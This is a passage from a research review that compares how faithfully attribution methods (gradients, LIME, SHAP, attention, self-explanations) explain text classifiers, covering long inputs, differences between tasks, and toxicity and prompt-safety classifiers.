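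| Gradient times input | 12.20 | 1.68 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 2.28 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 17.73 | 5.24 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| AtMan (suppresses attention to each token in turn) | 19.94 | 4.34 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| AT2 (learned weights for attention heads) | 21.15 | 6.62 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 41.75 | 18.83 | 5.6 | 10.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the falling shares that attribution gets much worse in long prompts. They are right for someone looking at the highlighted text. Even with Attention Bias Optimization, which learns how much extra attention to give each token, over four fifths of the colour in a 4,000-token prompt would lie on irrelevant words. In a 1,000-token example, AT2 put much of the colour on punctuation and words such as "the" and "of".

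The ratios instead measure how much more score a relevant token gets than the average token. They rose for Attention Bias Optimization and AT2, so these methods did not become worse at distinguishing relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. There were simply far more irrelevant tokens, each with a little score.

The ratio exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because its maximum rises from 13 at 1,000 tokens to 53 at 4,000. Comparing relevant tokens with irrelevant ones removes this limit. With Attention Bias Optimization, an average relevant token got 8.8 times the score of an irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and 12 times at 4,000. For AT2, the figures were 3.3 and 3.7.

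Both readings show a decline for the two gradient methods and AtMan. At 4,000 tokens, gradient times input assigned less score to the relevant text than uniform scoring would have. The decline may be specific to LLaMA-2. With Mistral, the ratios for both gradient methods rose slightly between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens.

Both readings favour methods that concentrate their scores on a few tokens. Suppose each of the 75 relevant tokens scores 3 and each of the other 3,925 scores 1. The relevant tokens then have 5.4% of the total score. Squaring every score raises that share to 14.7% without changing the ranking. Some of Attention Bias Optimization's lead may therefore come from its penalty on high biases, which sharpens the scores, rather than from a better ranking.

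A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long multiple-choice questions and measured accuracy. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B scored 81.7% using Attention Bias Optimization's ranking and 81.2% using AT2's. With 90% removed, it scored 65.1% and 56.0%, compared with 41.0% using the gradient norm. The optimised ranking therefore seems better at picking out a small set of useful tokens. However, accuracy measures whether the remaining text supports the correct answer, which may differ from the answer the model originally gave.

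Finding a password also differs from most classification because the answer appears in one sentence and everything else is filler. A long film review contains many opinions, so extra text usually adds evidence. The test therefore shows what happens when there are more words to choose from, but not what happens when evidence is repeated. It is more like searching a long document for one forbidden sentence than judging the tone of the whole document.

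### How long should a rationale be?

Larger rationales tend to get better scores. When Zhao and Aletras increased the size of rationales, both comprehensiveness and reversed sufficiency (higher is better) rose on all four datasets. But the measures also became worse at distinguishing real explanations from random ones, because a large enough random set of words also contains useful evidence. On MultiRC, for example, a rationale with 30% of the words scores higher than one with 20%, but the score is less trustworthy.

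Rationale size can also change which method performs better. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests of GPT-2 on German texts, attention had a lower win rate than gradients when the rationale contained 10% of the tokens (47% against 55%) and a much higher one when it contained half (67% against 42%). On French texts, rationale size made almost no difference.

Setting a rationale's length as a fixed percentage of the text works especially badly for very short texts. In an example from *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022), a fifth of "It's just incredibly dull" is a single word, and one method chose "incredibly". When the limit rose to 40%, the rationale became "incredibly dull". Chrysostomou and Aletras instead choose a length for each text. They mask the top-ranked word, then the top two, and so on up to a limit, and keep the length at which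 the classifier's output differs most from its output on the full text.

| Dataset | Average words | Limit | Average length chosen | Change in comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 18 | 20% | 16% | between −20% and 0 |
| AG News | 36 | 20% | 16% | between −10% and 0 |
| MultiRC | 305 | 20% | 15% | +10% |
| Evidence Inference | 363 | 10% | 7% | between 0 and +20% |

The last column compares these rationales with ones that always use the full limit, across six attribution methods. On the long datasets, the shorter rationales were at least as comprehensive as the longer ones. This can happen because the last words in a rationale may include evidence against the label, and removing those words raises the probability again. The losses on SST are puzzling, since the search could have chosen the full 20%. Sufficiency usually fell, by up to 30%, as expected when the classifier is given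 fewer words.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also let the procedure choose the attribution method and whether the rationale is scattered words or a continuous passage. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness reached 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the best fixed method with scattered words and 0.47 with continuous passages. Reversed sufficiency was 0.06, compared with 0.12 and 0.07 for those fixed methods. The gain is partly circular, because the procedure picks the rationale whose removal changes the output most, and comprehensiveness measures nearly the same thing. Choosing a length for each text makes sense if the user wants the words a prediction depends on. If the user wants words that are enough on their own, the procedure should instead find the shortest rationale that keeps the probability above a chosen level.

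### Cost as texts grow

Longer texts require more runs of the classifier, and each run takes longer. If a text is ten times as long, each run processes ten times as many tokens. Occlusion also needs ten times as many runs, so it takes at least 100 times as much computation. Beam search needs about 100 times as many runs, so it takes at least 1,000 times as much. The increase is even larger for very long texts, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length. Comparing each rationale with 50 random sets, as ICE does, multiplies the computation needed for testing by about 50.

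Choosing a rationale length takes less time with larger steps. For a 305-word text, adding one word at a time, up to 20% of the text, takes about 61 runs. Chrysostomou and Aletras instead added 2% of the tokens at a time, which made the process seven times faster on the datasets with long texts, with similar faithfulness.

Another option is to score sentences instead of words, as Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) do in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*. Their method also uses the results of earlier tests to choose each new one. It keeps an estimate of each sentence's contribution and of how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it draws a plausible value for every sentence, shows the model only the sentences with positive values, and updates the estimates from the probability of the original answer. Sentences that seem useful therefore appear often, but uncertain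 ones are still tested sometimes.

They tested this on question answering and summarisation with Llama 3.1. On one set of questions, they removed the top-ranked sentence and measured how similar the new answer was to the old one, with lower similarity being better. With 20 runs, their method scored 0.525 and SHAP 0.668. With 60 runs, the scores were 0.511 and 0.527. Choosing tests carefully thus matters most when few runs are available. Highlighting whole sentences gives less detail, since it doesn't show whether the model relied on "gorgeous" or on "film".

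Some classifiers reduce computation by processing only part of a long text. Parola and colleagues point out that BERT-type models handle only about 512 tokens, so developers may cut documents off, encode them in segments, or keep selected paragraphs such as the first and last. If they select paragraphs, an explanation of the classifier covers the classification but not the selection. A reviewer's main complaint will not be highlighted if it is in a discarded paragraph, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model processed the complaint and gave it little weight. A display for long documents should therefore mark the text that the classifier did not process.

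### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests how input length alone affects the faithfulness of explanations, with the classifier and task held fixed. A researcher could do this by making two longer versions of each of a set of short film reviews. One version would add neutral sentences, such as a cast list, which would give the explanation method more words to choose from but no new evidence. The other would repeat the evidence by adding paraphrases of the verdict.

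The researcher would run each method twice, once with a fixed number of classifier runs and once with a number that grows with the text. If LIME did badly on the neutral version only when the number was fixed, it had too few altered copies. If comprehensiveness fell for every method when the verdict was repeated, but sufficiency did not, redundancy would be the likely cause. The researcher could then compare deleting words with replacing them, using rationales of a fixed number of words and of a fixed share of the text. This would help to show how much of the remaining change comes from damage to the text. Some reviews could also contain a planted word that decides the label, so that the correct answer is known at every length. The researcher would have to check that the added sentences leave the classifier's probability roughly unchanged, because otherwise even a faithful explanation should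 change.

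## Do the rankings hold across sentiment, topic and inference tasks?

Classifiers for different tasks rely on different kinds of evidence, so a method that finds one kind may miss another. The label of a short review often depends on one or two words, such as "gorgeous". A news story about a football match contains "striker", "league", "penalty" and perhaps a dozen other sport words, and most of them could be removed without changing the classifier's label. In natural language inference, the evidence lies in the relation between two sentences. e-SNLI pairs the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" with the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". Neither "stick" nor "empty-handed" signals a contradiction by itself.

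If an inference classifier needs two words to detect a contradiction, deleting either one removes that prediction, whereas deleting one word from a football story barely changes a topic classifier's output. Raw scores therefore differ between tasks even for perfect explanations, so it is more useful to compare how the methods rank on each task.

A highlight can show that "stick" and "empty-handed" both matter, but not that they clash. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) therefore compares ordinary highlights with explanations that score pairs of words or pairs of longer passages.

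### Three tasks and three architectures

The first broad comparison came from Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They used e-SNLI, tweets labelled by sentiment, and long film reviews, with a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT for each. They judged every method on five criteria:

- agreement with the words people marked
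- faithfulness
- how well the scores predict the classifier's confidence
- whether two trained copies of a classifier with similar activations get similar explanations
- whether two texts that produce similar activations get similar explanations

To measure faithfulness, they masked tokens in steps of 10% up to 100%, highest scores first, and calculated the area under the curve of the classifier's performance. The table shows the results for BERT. Lower values mean more faithful explanations.

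| Method | e-SNLI | Tweets | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, norm | 37.1 | 37.0 | 50.2 |
| Plain gradient, norm | 38.0 | 39.3 | 49.1 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 42.2 | 59.0 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 52.2 | 69.0 |
| Shapley value sampling | 56.1 | 53.0 | 65.8 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 57.0 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| Random scores | 56.1 | 56.5 | 49.3 |

The ranking of the methods is very stable. The same four gradient methods took the first four places in all nine combinations of task and architecture: the mean and norm versions of the plain gradient, and the norm versions of gradient times input and guided backpropagation (a variant that passes back only positive gradients). With BERT, LIME came fifth on every task.

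The leading methods beat random scores by 17 points or more on e-SNLI and the tweets. On the film reviews, only the plain gradient's norm beat random scores, by 0.2 points, and its results varied by about 9 points between trained copies of BERT. The tweets and film reviews are both sentiment tasks, yet the results on the tweets are closer to those on e-SNLI. Text length is a likelier cause of the difference than task, since the reviews average 835 tokens and the other texts fewer than 30. BERT could also read no more than 512 tokens of each review.

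On e-SNLI, occlusion barely beat random scores, although it should suit inference if deleting either half of a contradiction removes the contradiction. The way tokens were removed may explain this result. Atanasova and colleagues computed occlusion by replacing tokens with a zero value but tested it by replacing them with mask tokens, so the scores and the test measured responses to different changes in the input.

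They conclude that gradient-based methods are best overall, based partly on an average of five criteria, of which faithfulness is only one. For BERT on e-SNLI, LIME had the highest average, 0.809, although its faithfulness score was 11 points worse than the best, because it scored well enough on other criteria, such as predicting the classifier's confidence. Agreement with people is also hard to compare between tasks, because random scores reach an agreement of 0.57 on the tweets, where people marked about half the words, and 0.08 on the film reviews.

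The rankings are less stable between studies. Basu and Chakraborty measured how much of BERT's prediction the top fifth of tokens preserved. LIME came first on SST-2 but third of four on IMDB. The table adds e-SNLI and two question-answering datasets; higher scores are better.

| Method | e-SNLI | BoolQ | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.450 | 0.058 | 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.406 | 0.070 | 0.071 |
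| Attention | 0.352 | 0.066 | 0.103 |
| Gradient | 0.383 | 0.071 | 0.079 |

Here LIME comes first on e-SNLI, where it had trailed the gradients in the 2020 study. The two studies use different tests, as one removes the highlighted words and the other keeps only those words. With SST-2 and IMDB included, the rankings again differ by text length. LIME leads on both short datasets, one for sentiment and one for inference, and comes last or second last on the three with long texts. However, none of the four methods was significantly better than random words on e-SNLI, and on the two question-answering datasets every method preserved about a tenth of the prediction or less.

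### Court cases

Legal documents are longer still. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses LegalBERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights an applicant claims a state violated. The median case has 984 words, and about 80% of cases exceed the model's limit of 512 tokens. For these, the classifier reads only the first and last 256 tokens.

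One study tested SHAP and integrated gradients on 200 cases, then retrained the classifier to try to make it fairer and tested them again. The retraining pushes apart the vectors of words with opposite meanings, such as words for warmth and coldness. The table shows sufficiency, measured as the absolute change in probability (lower is better).

| Tokens kept | SHAP | Integrated gradients | SHAP, retrained | Integrated gradients, retrained |
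|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.168 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.170 | 0.195 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.180 | 0.257 |

With the original classifier, the two methods are practically tied, but this may be due more to the test than to the methods. A rationale of 51 tokens should preserve a prediction much better than one of 5, but the scores hardly improve. Most cases concern only a few articles, so the probabilities for the others may stay low whatever the test masks, which would keep the average change small. El Kacemi and colleagues also gave SHAP only 128 altered copies per case, or one for every four tokens in a full-length input, and report no random baseline.

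Retraining worsened both methods' faithfulness scores without making the classifier fairer or clearly changing its accuracy. Integrated gradients went from slightly ahead of SHAP to behind it, though at 10% its results varied widely between training runs. Pairing the words at random instead of by opposite meaning worsened SHAP's sufficiency by a similar amount. The scores therefore depend on details of training that can't be inferred from the task or the accuracy.

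### Attention and gradients in generative models

For the seven generative models Basu and Chakraborty tested, results differ more between models than between tasks. The table shows win rates under deletion.

| Model | e-SNLI, attention | e-SNLI, gradient | AG News, attention | AG News, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0 | 29.5 | 70.8 | 48.7 |
| LFM2 | 66.6 | 45.3 | 57.0 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 86.4 | 83.7 | 56.0 | 44.2 |
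| Llama 3.1 | 85.2 | 97.2 | 47.5 | 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.3 | 53.9 | 62.2 | 55.1 |
| Mistral | 71.1 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek | 63.7 | 55.2 | 49.4 | 39.1 |
| Average | 73.5 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 48.5 |

On e-SNLI, gradient explanations beat random words 97.2% of the time for Llama 3.1 and 29.5% for GPT-2. Llama's win rate is still 90.1% when words are replaced instead of deleted. The GPT-2 result is harder to interpret because GPT-2 labels only about 31% of the pairs correctly, while random guessing among the three labels would get about 33%.

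Attention leads in 25 of 28 comparisons across the four datasets. The exceptions are Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI, Mistral on AG News and LFM2 on IMDB. The order of these two methods therefore mostly holds across tasks, but leading means little on AG News, where both methods do worse than random words for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek. Redundancy probably contributes, since a random fifth of a news story will often include a word that reveals the topic.

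The high win rates on e-SNLI do not show that the explanations capture the relation between the sentences. A rationale that keeps a fifth of a 16-token pair has about three tokens, all of which may come from the hypothesis. If a model has learned that "nobody" usually means contradiction, a rationale containing "nobody" will score well without any word from the premise.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend attention for short sentiment texts, inference and topics, except for Mistral on topics, where they recommend gradients. This advice does not hold for encoders. In their tests of BERT on e-SNLI, attention preserved less of the prediction than the other three methods did.

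### The same task with a different prompt

Changing GPT-2's instruction lowered attention's win rate on SST-2 and can also reverse which method leads. These pairs of prompts show the clearest reversals in Basu and Chakraborty's tests of GPT-2.

| Dataset | Prompt | Accuracy | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | standard | 52% | 72.7 | 62.0 |
| | minimal | 59% | 43.4 | 55.2 |
| AG News | standard | 47% | 71.1 | 48.8 |
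| | minimal | 65% | 62.8 | 67.9 |
| e-SNLI | standard | 31% | 63.7 | 14.7 |
| | true/false/unknown | 34% | 65.9 | 68.6 |

On IMDB, the two methods were within about two points of each other under all three prompts, although their win rates ranged from 33% to 75%.

The e-SNLI reversal is weak evidence, since GPT-2 was near chance with both prompts. AG News is more convincing because GPT-2 classifies 65% of stories correctly with the minimal prompt, while guessing among four topics would get 25%. Prompt wording doesn't explain every change in the results, though. In the main experiment, gradients had a win rate of 29.5% on e-SNLI, about twice the figure here for what is apparently the same prompt. A lead of three to five points could easily be noise, but the gap between the methods changed by far more, 27 points on AG News. Nobody has shown that larger models are equally sensitive to prompt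 wording.

### When the model picks the words itself

A language model can also explain its own classification by listing the words that mattered. This method belongs to neither family, since it uses no scores from inside the network and no search. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested three kinds of self-explanation with versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. The model lists the important words, blanks them out itself, or edits the text so that its answer would change. The researchers then give the altered text to the model in a new chat. The first two kinds pass if the model can no longer answer, and the third passes if its answer changes as requested.

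The results depended on the task, the model and the kind of explanation. The largest Llama 2 model gave consistently faithful edits only for sentiment (IMDB). Its word lists were faithful only for RTE, an inference dataset, and for simple made-up stories about where people are. On sentiment, edits worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and blanking out words for the larger Falcon. Llama 2's results changed little with the wording of the prompt, while GPT-2's win rates changed more. The cause of this difference is unclear because the models, explanations and tests all differ.

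An explanation can pass the check without being precise. One RTE item asks whether a news report implies that Hotmail raised its storage to 250MB. Llama 2 listed "Microsoft", "Hotmail", "storage capacity" and "250MB", but also "Google", "Yahoo" and "Lycos", which are irrelevant to the question. The list passed because the model could not answer with all those words removed. Asked to make a negative review of a film about Ned Kelly positive with as few edits as possible, Llama 2 rewrote nearly the whole review, and this also passed. Madsen and colleagues did not limit the size of explanations or compare them with random words.

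*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) penalises explanations padded with information the model did not use. The model receives a question with an added piece of information, answers, and states what it relied on. It makes an omission if it leaves out information that influenced the answer, and a false attribution if it names information that did not. The overall score is one minus the average of the two error rates, so a model that always names everything scores 0.5. The test covers whole pieces of supplied information, so it does not measure reliance on individual words.

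Training may make models' explanations of their own predictions more faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to give one-word explanations, using an attribution method's output as the correct answer. Faithfulness generally improved, with some evidence that the improvement extended to longer explanations and to tasks not used in training. But a model trained this way may also learn the attribution method's mistakes.

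Mayne and colleagues measure how far self-explanations improve other models' predictions, as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 0.09 out of a possible 0.30. The 18 models tested had gains of 11 to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer. This is the most encouraging evidence for self-explanations, but it comes from written descriptions of medical, business and ethical cases, so it does not settle whether sentiment is easier to explain than inference.

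*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Madsen and colleagues sampled each response once, with settings that keep such variation low, so their results show little about how often a second response would have passed the same test.

### Steering the sentiment of new text

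Zhang and colleagues measured how replacing one token in a prompt affects the sentiment of the generated text, which resembles a test of explanations but is not one. They gave Mistral 5,000 neutral prompts and used Attention Bias Optimization and other methods to find the token in each prompt that most influenced the sentiment of the continuation. They replaced that token with the word "negative" or "positive", let Mistral continue the text, and used a separate classifier to label the result.

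| Method that chose the token | Negative after inserting "negative" | Positive after inserting "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| AT2 | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| TDD (tracks how token predictions change along the prompt) | 75.4% | 59.9% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 80.2% | 68.3% |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 89.7% | 81.5% |

Attention Bias Optimization clearly finds better places to intervene. But the methods in this experiment explain the text Mistral generates, not the labels of the classifier, which only scores that text. Even for Mistral, each replacement both removes a token and inserts a strongly worded one. A position where inserting "negative" has a large effect therefore need not hold a word that influenced the original continuation. It may be a place where any new word would stand out, such as the subject of the last sentence.

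Comparing the results with those for unedited prompts cannot show how much of the rise from 53.6% comes from the word "negative" itself. Inserting the word at a random position would measure this. To test a sentiment classifier's explanation, the researchers would instead have to explain the label it gave to a finished text, remove the highlighted words and rerun the classifier.

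## How well do explanations work for classifiers of toxic or unsafe text?

Safety classifiers flag toxic comments, hateful posts or dangerous requests to a chatbot. A comment is toxic because it contains something harmful, but it is usually acceptable only because it contains nothing harmful. In sentiment classification, both labels depend on something present in the text, since positive reviews contain praise and negative ones contain criticism.

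### Why safety labels differ from sentiment labels

For example, the guard model in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) is instructed to copy out the offending words when it labels a prompt unsafe. When it labels a prompt safe, it is instructed to always give "safe prompt" as the explanation.

This is a problem for removal tests because deleting words from a safe prompt, as from a harmless Wikipedia comment, rarely changes its label, and an empty prompt is usually labelled safe too. Every rationale then has a comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero, so the scores do not distinguish a good explanation from a random one. Safe texts do contain positive evidence of safety when something in them looks dangerous. For example, the last two words of "How to kill a computer process?" make the request harmless.

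Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, treat any single reason as enough to call a text toxic, but consider a text non-toxic only if all the reasons for thinking it safe hold. They asked four language models to judge texts and give reasons, then asked whether each reason was sufficient or necessary. The models were generally poor at upholding their own reasons.

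Suppose a comment contains three insults, each giving a toxicity probability of 0.80 alone, and the classifier combines them as independent reasons. The full comment then scores 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, and deleting one insult lowers this only to 0.96. Even short toxic texts can therefore contain redundant evidence, just like long reviews.

However, a text can be hostile even when none of its words is offensive. One post in HateXplain blames refugees for "sucking up all the oxygen", and the hostility lies in the claim the words make together. Mothilal and colleagues consider word highlights fundamentally limited for such texts. A highlight can mark "refugees" and "oxygen", but it cannot show what the post implies about refugees.

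People also disagree about which words matter. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an agreement of 0.42 on HateXplain's labels and 0.49 on its rationales, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For a set of Portuguese comments about politicians, the figures are 0.75 and 0.62. Overlap with human rationales is therefore an unreliable measure even of plausibility.

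### Can highlights reveal reliance on group names?

A moderator may want to know whether a classifier flags a comment because it mentions Muslims. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra et al., 2025) measured this by swapping group names, for example replacing "Muslim" with "Christian", and recording how much the predicted probability changed. It then checked whether an explanation method's score for the group name predicted the size of this change. The paper compared 16 variants of explanation methods on the same toxicity classifiers, including a fine-tuned BERT and a prompted language model, Qwen3-4B.

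The table shows results for comments that mention race. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are in percentage points, and the swap correlation measures how well the scores predicted the effect of swapping.

| Method | Compr., BERT | Suff., BERT | Swap correlation, BERT | Compr., Qwen | Suff., Qwen | Swap correlation, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.1 | −2.8 | 0.40 | – | – | – |
| Occlusion | 13.2 | −0.9 | 0.62 | 20.1 | 13.7 | 0.27 |
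| Integrated gradients, mean | 10.7 | −0.4 | 0.45 | 14.2 | 16.1 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 6.0 | 2.3 | 0.21 | 11.5 | 17.9 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, norm | 4.8 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 12.3 | 16.1 | 0.32 |
| Attention | 4.5 | 3.2 | 0.62 | 10.3 | 17.2 | 0.14 |

DecompX and occlusion do best on the removal tests for BERT, and occlusion does best for Qwen. The Qwen figures may be unreliable because Wang and colleagues replaced words with padding tokens, which produced degenerate outputs when Basu and Chakraborty tried them on GPT-2. The table also has no random baseline. If it averages over both labels, comments classified as harmless will have pulled the scores towards zero.

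Success on the removal tests does not predict success on the swap test. With BERT, attention has the lowest comprehensiveness in the table but ties with occlusion for the best swap correlation. Wang and colleagues point out that the removal tests mask words of any kind, whereas the swap test replaces only group names. A classifier that raised the toxicity score equally for any mention of religion would rely on "Muslim", yet swapping in "Christian" would change nothing. A faithful highlight of "Muslim" would then be good evidence that the classifier uses the word, but not that it treats religious groups unequally.

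Asking a language model which of its predictions were biased worked much less well than using its gradients. Qwen3-4B judged only 86 of its 4,000 predictions to be biased, and swapping groups changed those 86 by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for the others. When Wang and colleagues instead flagged the half of the predictions with the largest gradient norms on group names, swapping groups changed the flagged half by 5.0 points on average and the rest by 0.1.

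Highlights gave people mixed help in a small study with six annotators and 48 comments. The size of occlusion's scores helped most, with a correlation of 0.43 between the annotators' bias ratings and the measured effect of swapping. The norm of gradient times input got the best ratings for interpretability, but its correlation was only 0.12.

Developers can also train a classifier to have low attribution scores on group names. This reduced several measures of bias, but it made some explanations less useful for finding the bias that remained. The decline was largest for attention, particularly when the training had penalised attention itself. Occlusion and most gradient-norm methods remained useful.

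### Explicit insults and their context

Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, explain classifiers with a technique from fluid mechanics called dynamic mode decomposition. They treat the vectors h_t that a language model computes at successive tokens as the path of a moving point. They fit a matrix A so that h_(t+1) is close to A h_t, break A down into patterns of movement called modes, and keep five modes φ_i. A token's score is

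s_t = Σ_i |(h_t − h_(t−1)) · φ_i| / ‖φ_i‖

So a token scores highly if it moves the model's state far along the main patterns. Fitting A is an optimisation, but the scores come from activations, so this is a visualisation-based method. Like raw attention, the scores do not depend on which label we ask about, and a token can move the state far without affecting the decision.

To test faithfulness, Joshi and colleagues replaced the top-ranked words with blank space and measured the fall in accuracy. The table gives this fall in per cent for three fine-tuned language models. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, without using their order.

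| Model | Method | Negative reviews | Positive reviews | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Integrated gradients | 12.2 | 15.2 | 50.7 |
| | PCA | 13.7 | 18.7 | 56.9 |
| | DMDIntel | 12.6 | 19.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3 | Integrated gradients | 15.8 | 19.1 | 57.0 |
| | PCA | 12.7 | 26.2 | 47.8 |
| | DMDIntel | 10.8 | 25.4 | 44.3 |
| Mistral | Integrated gradients | 26.8 | 8.5 | 34.8 |
| | PCA | 19.8 | 20.3 | 51.2 |
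| | DMDIntel | 17.8 | 21.7 | 44.5 |

Joshi and colleagues' method comes last of the three on hateful posts for Llama and Qwen, although they write that it always ranks first or second. They suggest that integrated gradients do well on these posts by isolating explicit terms, but miss less obvious words that matter in context.

The evidence for this is limited and comes mainly from comparing the highlights with lists of important words written by GPT-4.1. On HateXplain, the top ten words from integrated gradients included 60 to 62% of the listed words, and those from DMDIntel included 64 to 65%. The lists record what GPT-4.1 considers important, so agreement with them measures plausibility. If blanking explicit terms affects the prediction most, the classifier may rely on them, and a highlight that omits the context would then be correct. Integrated gradients also do not always rank explicit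 terms first. In one abusive post, they ranked "bag" above every slur for Qwen.

Blanking words reduced accuracy far more on hateful posts than on reviews. A hateful post tends to look like an ordinary post once its insults are removed, while removing the opinions from a review leaves no obvious alternative label. The reviews were also longer, at up to 100 tokens compared with 70 for the posts. Without a random baseline, we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the explanations, so it does not show that hate speech is easier to explain.

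### Training a classifier to have better highlights

Li, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *ToxiTrace*, change the classifier so that its gradients point at toxic passages. They work on Chinese, where models usually read single characters and ordinary highlights are scattered over fragments of phrases. The main steps are:

1. Train a RoBERTa classifier on toxic and non-toxic texts.
2. Use its gradients to find passages with high scores.
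3. Ask a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to correct the boundaries of these passages and find others.
4. Continue training the classifier, with a penalty if its gradients do not favour the resulting passages.

The central part of the penalty is the average, over every toxic token i and every other token j, of

max(0, g_j − g_i + 1)

where g is the size of the gradient at a token. In an English example, if "idiot" had a gradient of 1.2 and "councillor" one of 0.5, the pair would add 0.3 to the penalty. The pair would stop adding to it once the gradient on "idiot" reached 1.5. Further terms keep gradients on harmless tokens low and those on toxic tokens high, and teach the classifier to separate arguments that a text is toxic from arguments that it is not.

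On 2,533 texts with toxic passages marked by people, the trained model identified those passages with an F1 score of 77.9 (F1 balances missed passages against false alarms). Explanations of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier scored 59.1 with integrated gradients, 38.5 with LIME and 37.5 with attention. Part of the gain came from selecting continuous passages, which raised the score of the ordinary model's gradients from 52.3 to 65.1 without retraining. Accuracy on one toxicity dataset rose slightly, from 82.7% to 83.8%.

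These span scores measure plausibility, and they depend partly on Gemini's corrections. Without those corrections, the model found 66% of the human-marked passages instead of 86%, but 80% of its highlights were correct instead of 71%. An ordinary classifier probably relies on a narrower set of expressions than people mark. Training can broaden that set, but doing so changes the classifier.

Li and colleagues also masked the extracted passages, which lowered the predicted probability of toxicity more for the trained model than for the ordinary one. Masking the same number of random tokens instead raised the trained model's average probability from 0.887 to 0.902. Because random masking did not lower the probability, the drop is fairly good evidence that the trained model relies on the passages it highlights. The comparison with the ordinary model is weaker evidence because both the classifier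 and the masked passages differ.

Other researchers train attention directly to match human rationales. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), the strongest setting raised overlap with annotators' rationales from 0.019 to 0.572. The researchers chose a weaker setting, where comprehensiveness was 0.417, lower than that of LIME applied to an earlier classifier.

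Muscato and colleagues reimplemented this method, here called supervised attention, and an alternative that first trains the model to predict hidden parts of the human rationales. The results differ between the two languages.

| Dataset | Training | Overlap with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Predicting rationales | 0.141 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| | Supervised attention | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
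| Portuguese comments | Predicting rationales | 0.447 | 0.158 | 0.046 |
| | Supervised attention | 0.716 | 0.454 | −0.036 |

Supervised attention agreed more with people and had better (lower) sufficiency on both datasets. Comprehensiveness fell slightly on HateXplain but nearly tripled on the Portuguese comments. Although the rows describe different classifiers, the HateXplain result shows that highlights can be more plausible without being more comprehensive.

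### Do word labels predicted beside the decision explain it?

A guardrail is a classifier that checks prompts before they reach a chatbot. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) built one that flags unsafe words as well as unsafe prompts. A single encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. One output combines the vectors and labels the whole prompt, and another labels each word.

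GPT-4o-mini supplied the word labels for training. Language models tend to accept the premise of a question, so Islam and Surdeanu asked the model both why each prompt was safe and why it was unsafe. They used its answers only if it rejected the false premise, and kept only the words that appeared in both answers. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", these were "hack" and "steal personal data". This produced labels for 66 to 86% of the prompts, depending on the dataset.

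The table shows F1 scores for finding the labelled unsafe words, with the larger models trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| SHAP | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| Word labeller on its own | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| Guardrail with both outputs | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |

These scores measure plausibility, and the comparison with SHAP is biased in the guardrail's favour. The guardrail was trained on GPT-4o-mini's word labels, and the test labels were made in the same way. SHAP explains a separate classifier that was not trained on those labels. If that classifier relies on other words, a faithful SHAP explanation should score badly on this test.

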